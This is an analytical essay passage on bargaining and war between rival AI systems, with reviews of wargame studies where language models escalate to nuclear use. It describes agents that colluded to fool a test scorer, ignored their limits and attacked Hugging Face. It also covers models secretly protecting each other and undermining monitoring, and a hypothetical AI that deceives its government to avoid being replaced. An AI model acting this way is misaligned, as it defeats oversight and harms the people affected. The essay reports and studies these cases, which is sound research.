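When a prize seems impossible to share, such as a throne or control of the only factory that makes a certain chip, rivals can still take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a deal both sides prefer to war always exists if fighting makes them lose something. If two AIs with equal odds of winning fight over a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 in the war, each ends up with 40 on average. Tossing a coin for the prize instead gives each 50 on average. The coin toss is better even for an AI that sees no value in a share of the prize.

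After the toss, the loser has nothing and could still get 40 by fighting, so the two sides need some way to make the loser accept the result. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case of the commitment problem.

### When one side is about to become stronger

The commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting. Suppose the prize yields 10 in each round, and each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. The prize's total value is then 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 100. A has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 percent chance from the next round on. War would still reduce each side's payoff by 10.

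If A fights now, it can expect 40. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the full 10 in the first round. After that, A can be sure only of what it could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10. That is worth 9 today because it comes a round later. So if B then gives A no more than that, peace is worth at most 19 to A, and A does better by attacking at once.

B would like to prevent this. A binding promise to give A 4.5 in every round would be worth 45 to A and leave B with 55, and both would prefer that to the 40 each can expect from war. But once B is stronger, it can demand up to 90, because A would get only 10 by fighting. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

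A can believe only promises that B will have reason to keep. From the second round on, B can get 70 by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 30 for A, worth 27 today. With the 10 from the first round, B's best believable offer is worth 37 to A, which is less than 40.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *V* be the total value of the prize, *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub> what the two sides can get by fighting now, *M*′<sub>B</sub> what B can get by fighting in the next round, and δ the discount factor (0.9 here). The sides fight if

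δ*M*′<sub>B</sub> − *M*<sub>B</sub> > *V* − (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is B's gain in power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. Here B gains 0.9 × 70 − 40 = 23, but the two would save only 20.

A smaller or slower shift might not lead to war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 25 percent, B could credibly offer 41.5. If it fell to 20 percent over three rounds, by ten percentage points a round, B could offer about 49, because it would have more time to compensate A before becoming strong. Negotiating in milliseconds would not help in this way unless B could also hand over something valuable quickly. Computer chips might work well, since giving them up would both compensate A and slow B's rise.

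### Why AI progress could make the shifts larger

Goldstein expects AI progress to cause large shifts in power because developers keep training models with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI could speed up its own development. Abrupt shifts in power have preceded wars. One of his examples is Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia.

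His argument is about people and AIs, where people can expect the AIs to keep gaining power. Two AI systems might improve together, so rapid progress shifts power between them only if one benefits first, for instance by finishing a new model four months before its rival. The rival would then have a reason to attack before the model was ready.

Some deals would shift power. Goldstein thinks people and AIs would struggle to compromise over whether an AI may improve itself or whether people may keep an off-switch, because even a limited concession makes one side stronger. But according to Powell, Fearon showed that rivals can reach such deals peacefully if each concession changes the balance only slightly. In Powell's version of the model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a concession would have to change one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.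 So handing over a thousand chips at a time would probably be safer than handing over the only factory that can make them.

Powell finds the same mechanism when there is an advantage to striking first. A side that chooses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to attack first. If whoever strikes first in the original example wins 65 percent of the time, each side can expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 gives both sides that much. A secure ability to retaliate makes deals easier to reach because it reduces the gain from a surprise attack.

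### When peace is expensive

A standoff can also fail because it costs too much to maintain. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses this example to show that most bargaining models leave out the money countries have to spend on weapons even when they don't use them.

Suppose A and B divide the prize equally, but each has to spend 15 to protect itself from the other. Peace is now worth 35 to each, while war is still worth 40, because the winner no longer has to protect itself. Both would do better if they cut their spending to 5, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

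Powell also describes wars that benefit a country's rulers more than the country. An AI system working for a government might have a similar motive. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of being replaced by a successor with different goals under peace, but only a 10 percent chance if its side wins a war. The government would get 50 from peace and 40 from war, because war destroys a fifth of the prize. The AI benefits only if it isn't replaced, so peace is worth 25 to it and war is worth 36. It might therefore tell the government that no deal is possible.

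### What AI systems could show each other

AI systems might be able to solve some of these problems by reading each other's code. DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and their co-authors have studied conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals private information only if the other program meets certain conditions.

For example, suppose B has found a flaw in A's power supply that raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. B wants better terms, but A would repair the flaw if B revealed it. With conditional disclosure, B's program first inspects A's program and reveals the flaw only if A's program will use the information solely to set fair terms. The two programs might do this inside a sealed computer that reports the agreed split and then erases all its data. Bluffing would also become harder, because if strong systems can safely prove their strength, a system that refuses to do so is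 probably weak.

But A would learn from the split that B had found something, and might start looking for it. Fake code, hidden copies and values that are hard to read could also defeat this kind of inspection, just as they could prevent a merger.

Inspection could also make B's promise of 4.5 a round believable if it showed that B would keep paying after becoming stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem between countries, namely how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. The rivals would have to check that the AI systems they knew about were safe and that there were no powerful systems they didn't know about. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

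A safe system might also help build an unsafe successor. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help unless its successor had the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely difficult, and it could make a badly chosen rule permanent.

Better information doesn't always lead to peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If system A read system B's code and found that B would never tolerate a rival, A might attack sooner than if it had remained unsure.

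### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding commitments could also cause wars. In the original example, A could change its own code so that it would fight unless it got 59. B would then give in, because it would get 41 that way and 40 by fighting. But B could make the same kind of commitment first. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself before the other does, which Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race in 2019.

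If both bind themselves to demanding 59 at the same moment, their demands add up to 118 and they fight. A might still take that risk. Binding itself gains A 9 if B doesn't do the same (59 instead of 50 from an equal split), and loses it 1 if B does (40 from fighting instead of 41 from giving in). A therefore does better by binding itself if it thinks the chance that B will do so is below 90 percent. If a war would leave each side at −100 instead of 40, that threshold falls to 6 percent. Very destructive weapons would thus make binding less attractive, but the war would be much worse if both sides did it anyway.

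People can make commitments like this too, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. But an AI could rewrite itself in seconds, perhaps before it had thought carefully about the consequences. It might even avoid learning what its rival had done, because a system that knows about a rival's commitment has a reason to give in. Kokotajlo worried that this pressure could push AIs into rash commitments early on, when they knew least.

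One defence against greedy demands is to refuse them some of the time. If A demands 59 and B refuses half the time, A can expect 49.5, slightly less than it would get from an equal split. B loses little by refusing, because it gets 40 instead of 41. But this deters A only if A knows about the policy before making its demand, and each refusal means a real war.

### Different ideas of a fair deal

Two systems that both want to be fair may still fail to agree. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war over it. After the losses from fighting, war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so a deal would save them 20 in total. A thinks they should share this saving equally, which would give A 70 and B 30. B thinks they should choose the most equal split that leaves A no worse off than war would, which is 60 for A and 40 for B. Either split would avoid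 a war, but A is asking for 70 and B for 40, which add up to more than 100.

Two AI systems will fight if each has committed itself to rejecting offers it considers unfair and no offer seems fair to both. Clifton and several co-authors call this kind of conflict normative disagreement. It could arise by accident if two companies each trained an AI to bargain fairly but used different examples of fairness.

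The systems could settle on a compromise of 65 to 35, or toss a coin to decide whose rule to use. But an AI that always met its rival halfway would be easy to exploit. Its rival could invent a rule that gave itself 90, call it fair, then ask for a compromise. An AI therefore needs to be flexible when a rival honestly disagrees about what is fair, while still resisting this trick, and it may be hard to tell the two cases apart. The companies could reduce the problem by agreeing on a bargaining rule before they deploy their systems.

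### Keeping a war limited

If bargaining fails, the two sides can still try to limit the damage. Goldstein models this as a game where each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits its war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore fight a limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

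Countries often limit their wars without a formal agreement by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, limits that both sides can easily recognise. A river or coastline can mark where the fighting stops, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is equally clear. A limit works best if it protects both sides similarly. For example, a country may spare its enemy's cities because its own cities are also vulnerable.

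Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing in a war between AIs and people. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return for their own safety. He suggests creating limits on purpose. People could publish a list matching each human city to a group of computers, or give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

Two AI systems would have more in common with each other than with people, since both would have data centres and stored copies. They might agree never to destroy an enemy's last copy. That could keep a war between them limited, but it would not help people who lost electricity because of the fighting. Rules that also protected power stations and hospitals would be better for people, and the AIs might accept such rules if they depended on the same electricity.

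### Reassuring a rival

A system that is about to become much stronger may not intend to attack anyone, but it still has to convince its rivals of this, or they may attack while they can. Patell and Guest explain why convincing them is harder than it seems.

A country proves very little about its good faith by spending a large sum that it can't recover whatever it does later, because an aggressive country would be willing to spend as much. An aggressive country also wants to avoid being attacked before it becomes dominant, and it has even more to gain from this than a peaceful country does.

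A promise is more convincing if whoever makes it would lose something by breaking it. But the loss has to be greater than the gain from dominance, which might be enormous. Voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may no longer be strong enough to do so. A country's aims can also change when new leaders take over, and an AI's aims might change with its next upgrade.

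In the earlier example, B could gain 35 by breaking its promise after becoming stronger, since it would get 90 instead of 55. It would keep the promise if breaking it meant losing something worth more than 35. Patell and Guest suggest placing valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which could seize or destroy them if the owner attacked. For example, the United States might keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely.

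This plan has several weaknesses. Chips worth 35 today might be worth very little to a system that could soon make thousands of times as many. B might also become strong enough to take them back by force, although it would then have to attack A and the chips at the same time. Two AI systems might again lack a third party that both trusted.

Patell and Guest also propose weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner might get around this limit by faking an attack, and an enemy might keep the weapons from firing by hiding a real one. Weapons that stop working outside a certain area would be easier to build, because they would only need to detect their own location. These ideas depend on technology that doesn't yet exist, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits today.

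The prospects for peace are better if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose B might soon gain a decisive advantage over A. Peace is worth 50 to A unless B gains the advantage and uses it against A, in which case it is worth nothing. Attacking now is worth 40. If A is sure that B will gain the advantage, it will keep the peace only if it is at least 80 percent confident that B will show restraint. If A thinks B has only a 50 percent chance of gaining it, 60 percent confidence is enough. Several weak forms of reassurance might together provide that much. But if A learned that B was certain to gain the advantage, the same reassurance might no longer be enough.

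## How present AI models behave towards rivals and one another

The arguments about war and bargaining between AI systems rest mostly on theory. But researchers have put today's language models in charge of imaginary countries in nuclear crises and had them play games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) joined an attack on a real company without anyone asking them to.

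### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran fictional nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases led to the deployment of nuclear weapons. In another 2024 wargame, about a crisis between the United States and China, Max Lamparth and his co-authors found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

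Newer models have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

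In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and attacks where he could see the opponent's response, and the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, because its opponents learned that it would not answer their attacks, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of those, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. The open-ended games give some support to Carlsmith's worry that good values can be a disadvantage in a contest. The deadline games suggest that peaceful behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour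 in another. The date of an AI's own replacement could be such a deadline in a standoff.

The players' announcements did little to prevent conflict. Claude accurately announced 84 percent of its mild actions, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it. This is only weak evidence that AI systems would need more than promises to reassure each other, because the game gave players no way to make binding commitments.

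Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn, and their game had ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Sharing the same weights did not make the two Claudes allies once they had opposing roles. This supports counting the parties in a standoff by their aims, as the opening section did, rather than by the model they run on.

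### Whether the models or the rules caused the escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap between the two actions was larger. For example, a side gained territory if it began a major conventional operation while the other only protested. A player with a big enough lead won at once. This makes it less surprising that no model made a concession.

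The rules also removed most of the reasons for peace that earlier sections described. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so few deals could leave both better off. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Payne's results are therefore better evidence about a contest in which escalation wins than about deterrence by a secure second strike.

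Random accidents made the games even more violent. When a player took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents could never make an action milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, while Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

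According to a calculation in the same post, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes on military targets, or anything worse, in at most 11 percent of its actions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling nuclear use "near-universal". Both can be right, because an average game had about 16 turns, or 31 actions by the two players together. If each action had an 11 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 97 percent of games would contain at least one. For a standoff, the share of games with a strike may matter more than the share of actions, since one strike could be enough to end it.

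The models' instructions may also have influenced their choices. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. In every game about shifting power, models argued for acting before the balance changed, which is the reasoning behind Powell's commitment problem. But in one of these games, Claude noted that the scenario itself included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne answers the general criticism about instructions by pointing out that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role.

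In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report different results from a game with different rules. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. They found a way out of the crisis, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In a third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

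League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times, so the difference could be due to chance. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie think models escalate because the writing they learn from contains much more about threats and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

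If models escalate mainly because they are told to win, two systems with modest goals might coexist peacefully in a standoff, while two under orders from rival armies might not. If the tendency comes from the training text, nearly every model would share it, and a system could not expect its rival to be calmer than itself. For now, Payne's games give weak support to the view that rivalry ends in war. League and Dawson's first two versions give even weaker support to the view that rivals can keep the peace, and they don't show that this peace would protect anyone else.

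### How consistent the models are

Deterrence works better if a system responds to the same situation in the same way each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of AI models with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. In each scenario, a model advised a real country by choosing one answer from a list. In the escalation scenarios, it could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

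Baidu's ERNIE threatened or used nuclear weapons least often, in 8 percent of its answers about escalation, and Zhipu's GLM did so most often, in 23 percent. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers and the use of nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent, both the highest rates of any model. A single average of how warlike a model is would not show both tendencies.

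A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, about what would be expected if it gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time. Suppose a system in a standoff had a 1.9 percent chance of launching an attack in each crisis, independently of the other crises. After 36 crises, there would be an even chance that it had attacked at least once. A developer who tested it in five crises would probably see no attack.

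Details that might seem unimportant also changed the answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea in an otherwise identical situation. Three chose them more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Some of these differences might be sensible, since countries differ in what they can do without nuclear weapons, but a model might also be repeating what people usually write about North Korea. League and Dawson saw something similar in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model playing a powerful AI with a rival might likewise copy AIs from science fiction.

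These questions involved no opponent who could respond, and the models were advising governments, not protecting themselves. The results are therefore better evidence about how AI advises human leaders than about how AI systems would behave in a contest with one another. They are also evidence against treating a model's behaviour in one wargame as a fixed trait. It is hard to say whether newer models are more warlike than those of 2024, because the studies used different scenarios, rules and measures of escalation.

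### Games of cooperation

In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which AI models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game that rewards cheating, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Payne reports that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Claude adapted to its opponent. The models also took into account how much longer a game was likely to last.

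Punishment can make peace worthwhile even for a selfish player. In the earlier example about legal rights, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 10 once (60 instead of 50). If the opponent then fights in every later round, the attacker loses 30 each time (20 instead of 50). Keeping the peace is therefore better as long as the chance of another round is always above 25 percent. Gemini's behaviour slightly supports the hope that rivals could restrain one another in this way. But a player of this game can't destroy its opponent. If one AI could eliminate another in the first round, the victim couldn't punish it later unless hidden copies survived.

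More capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. Two studies compared ordinary language models with reasoning models in public goods games. In one example of such a game, four players each have 100 points and decide whether to put them in a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. If one player keeps its points, it ends up with 250 and the others with 150. If nobody contributes, they all stay at 100.

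In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), ordinary models cooperated about as well as people do, while reasoning models often failed to keep cooperation going. The players could enforce the group's norms through punishment, so the lack of that option can't explain the failures. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) covers six games and includes a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less, and everyone in them earned less over repeated rounds.

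This is slight evidence against the view that capable systems would settle with one another, since the models that reasoned more missed out on more of the available gains. However, Dai expected AIs to cooperate because they could merge or check each other's code, and public goods games normally allow neither. Both studies also tested early reasoning models, which may have worked out that keeping their points earned the most in a single round without planning for later rounds. A model that planned further ahead might cooperate out of self-interest.

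### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case of AIs cooperating against instructions began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents ran on several of OpenAI's models, and the company meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

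Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents, and began to leave messages for them. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

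The agents soon developed something like a management structure. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low. The successor assigned hundreds of jobs, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of them to others. METR's team found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that started with this coordinator. The agents also agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing work. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

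These agents had almost no reason to compete. Each was trying to get a passing score, and one agent's pass did not lower another's chances. A general way of fooling the scorer would have helped them all, so they lost very little by sharing information. If only one agent could have passed, each would have had a reason to hide its discoveries or mislead the rest. All the agents also came from one developer. The incident therefore shows agents forming a bloc, but provides very little evidence about whether rivals can make peace.

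In a standoff, the bloc would count as a single power, even though its owner had tried to keep its members apart. This weakly supports the view that one system would win, because a developer's many copies might combine their strength without being told to. It is also a problem for using AIs to police one another, because two copies of a model may prefer to help each other even when a developer has assigned one to watch the other. A rival developer's model might be a better monitor, but the incident provides no evidence about that.

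The attack also gives some support to the view that AIs would make deals with one another at human expense. The agents organised themselves without merging or proving that they were trustworthy. They ignored the limits people had set, and METR reports that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused, and a LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes that agent's judgement that the attack was "malicious". Its refusal did not stop the attack, but a few dissenters could protect people if they warned someone or if the other agents needed their help.

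We can't infer from the 700 attackers how often AI agents would behave like this. Most of the agents OpenAI started never used the message board, and many of those that did had an impossible task. METR's team had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where it notes otherwise. One reader on LessWrong considered these terms far too restrictive for an independent investigation.

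Some evidence from smaller tests also suggests that models protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Berkeley researchers saw models do this without being told to.

### From these tests to a real standoff

Wargames could either exaggerate or understate the danger that AI models would escalate a real crisis. Starting a nuclear war in a wargame has no real consequences, so a model that recognises the simulation may escalate more readily, just as people who would never order a real attack will sacrifice whole armies in a board game. A model might also behave better than usual because it expects someone to read its answers. Neither possibility is easy to rule out.

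The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence in this respect, because the agents broke into real systems. They knew they were being tested and spent days trying to work out how the scorer would judge them, but they did not obey the test's limits. They may have thought of the attack mainly as a step towards passing, so it is still uncertain how they would behave if they understood that they could start a war.

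A system in a standoff would also need lasting aims, because threats and reputation have little effect on a system whose aims are all short-term. Models in these experiments had a goal for one question or one game. The OpenAI agents were working towards a score, and activity on their message board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. But the first coordinator passed its project to a successor, so a shared project could outlast the agents working on it, even if no single agent has aims that last for years.

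Researchers could test the question more directly by putting agents from two developers on the same isolated network, giving them tasks that only one group can pass, and observing whether they share information, sabotage each other or agree to split the reward. They could then let the agents make binding deals and check whether this reduces the sabotage. To test whether AIs would make deals at humans' expense, researchers could add a weaker third player, run by people, whose points the two groups could divide between them. If agents from rival developers repeatedly took that player's points while keeping their promises to each other, that would be much stronger evidence for the fourth position than results from 700 agents with the same developer and goal.

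## Whether rivalry lowers or raises the total risk

With a single winner, most of the danger comes at once, because the outcome depends on whether that one system is aligned. A standoff spreads the danger over time, because war could break out in any year. Bostrom calls the danger of making a transition a "step risk" and the danger of remaining in some condition a "state risk". A state risk that seems negligible in any one year can add up to more than a large step risk.

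### One gamble or many years of risk

If the chance of a catastrophic war is *r* in every year of a standoff, the chance of at least one such war within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows either risk for AI. If a standoff has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk reaches about 39 percent in 50 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it reaches only about 5 percent. If a single winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the 1 percent standoff is safer for about 22 years, after which its accumulated risk is larger. The 0.1 percent standoff stays safer for more than two centuries. Someone who gives a single winner only a 10 percent chance of being aligned, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, should consider even the 1 percent standoff safer for about 229 years.

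This comparison treats all catastrophes as equally bad. *Against racing to AGI* calls an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral harm, so a war with billions of survivors and human extinction both qualify. Someone who considers permanent loss of control ten times as bad as such a war would treat a 39 percent chance of war like a 4 percent chance of losing control, and would prefer the standoff even after 50 years. However, the survivors of a war might rebuild and enter another standoff, which could lead to another war.

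The single winner might also remain dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that misalignment or misuse could appear long after the first highly capable system, for example in a later, more powerful version. If a winner that passed the first test still carried a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the standoff, with its risk of 1 percent a year, would remain safer for about 28 years instead of 22.

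### How the standoff ends

The total risk also depends on what replaces the standoff. The table below assumes that the standoff lasts 20 years. It also assumes that a treaty would then remove all further danger, that a victory by one system would carry its own chance of catastrophe, and that a merger between the systems would have a 50% chance of leaving people with nothing.

| How the standoff ends | Total risk at 1% a year | Total risk at 0.1% a year |
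|---|---|---|
| A treaty that holds | 18% | 2% |
| A winner with a 5% chance of catastrophe | 22% | 7% |
| A winner with a 20% chance of catastrophe | 35% | 22% |
| A merger | 59% | 51% |

If the standoff ends with a winner as dangerous as the one people avoided at the start, they have only postponed that danger and added a risk of war. The delay is worthwhile if they use it to make the eventual winner safer. If the risk of war is 1 percent a year, they would have to cut the winner's risk from 20 percent to about 2 percent to keep the total risk from rising. If it is 0.1 percent a year, cutting the winner's risk to 18 percent would be enough.

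The table also assumes that the standoff begins safely. If there were a 15 percent chance that the systems would turn on people at the start, and the war risk were 1 percent a year, the standoff would be safer than the 20 percent gamble only for its first six years.

A takeover could also happen later, for instance once robots had replaced the people who run power stations. If the chance of a takeover were 1 percent a year, the total risk would pass 20 percent in about 20 years, even if the risk of war were only 0.1 percent a year. Better relations between the systems wouldn't necessarily help, since systems on good terms might be more likely to reach an agreement at human expense.

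### What the Cold War record shows

The Cold War offers some evidence of how dangerous a balance of power can be, and of how badly people can misjudge that danger. Bertrand Russell wrongly predicted that ruin or world government would come by 2000 unless something "quite unforeseeable" happened. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a large stock of bombs.

In the late 1940s, Russell wanted the West to stop this balance from forming. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* describes his plan for an American-led alliance that would grow into a world government. The alliance would threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join or to accept international control of atomic energy. The article argues that Russell meant the threat to prevent a war, though he accepted that it might lead to one. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he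 preferred to invite the Soviet Union and go ahead without it if it refused.

Russell's plan was a gamble meant to avoid a long period of state risk. A threat with a 30 percent chance of starting an atomic war would have been worth making if such a war was 90 percent likely anyway, but reckless if it was only 20 percent likely. People who are sure that a standoff between AI systems must end in war could take a similarly reckless gamble, such as helping one system take control before anyone knows whether it is aligned.

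The 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 are good evidence against a forecast as gloomy as Russell's. A 90 percent chance of war within 50 years means about 4.5 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of 77 years without a war is only 3 percent. But the record is much less useful for telling smaller risks apart. The chance of 77 years without a war is 46 percent if the risk is 1 percent a year, and 93 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who started out thinking these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only about 67 percent, even though the two rates have very different implications for a standoff.

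Survivors also see a biased sample. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no observers, so every observer finds a record without such a war, however high the risk was. The bias is weaker for wars that would have left many survivors, as most nuclear wars probably would.

The near misses also provide evidence. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was a false alarm.

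Suppose there were ten incidents this serious in 77 years. If each had a 5 percent chance of ending in war, the risk was about 0.65 percent a year. If each had a 1 percent chance, it was about 0.13 percent. The history isn't enough to tell which figure is closer, because the same incident can look like proof that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky.

It is also hard to say whether AI systems would have handled these incidents better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Kenneth Payne's view that an AI programmed to assume its opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. A more capable system might avoid those mistakes but could make others that people haven't anticipated.

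*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also argues that the absence of nuclear war has made states complacent, although deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. Failure is almost certain if the yearly risk of war never falls below some fixed level above zero. Even at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a war reaches 50 percent after about 693 years. But if the risk began at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the total chance of war would never exceed about 18 percent. A standoff could therefore last a very long time without disaster if the parties kept making it safer.

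They might have less time to do so than the superpowers had. The main nuclear weapons changed fairly slowly after the 1950s, and neither side found a reliable defence against the other's missiles. Rapid AI progress could change the balance of power many more times each year. If every major change had a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war, one change every five years would create a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent, while one every month would create a risk of about 6 percent. The number of years of peace between the superpowers is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI standoff would last.

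### The race before the standoff

The systems in a standoff would have whatever faults their developers left in them, so the total risk includes the risk from the race to build them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

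A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be. Let the leader be ahead by Δ, with safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when

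*s* = Δ / *e*,

with *s* capped at 1. A leader that chose more safety than this would invite the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, for instance, the leader's safety is 50 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.06, its safety falls to 10 percent.

In the model, more teams and better information can also increase the danger. The table uses the paper's formulas for teams at maximum enmity whose capabilities can differ by up to twice the advantage gained from dropping every precaution.

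| What each team knows about capabilities | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

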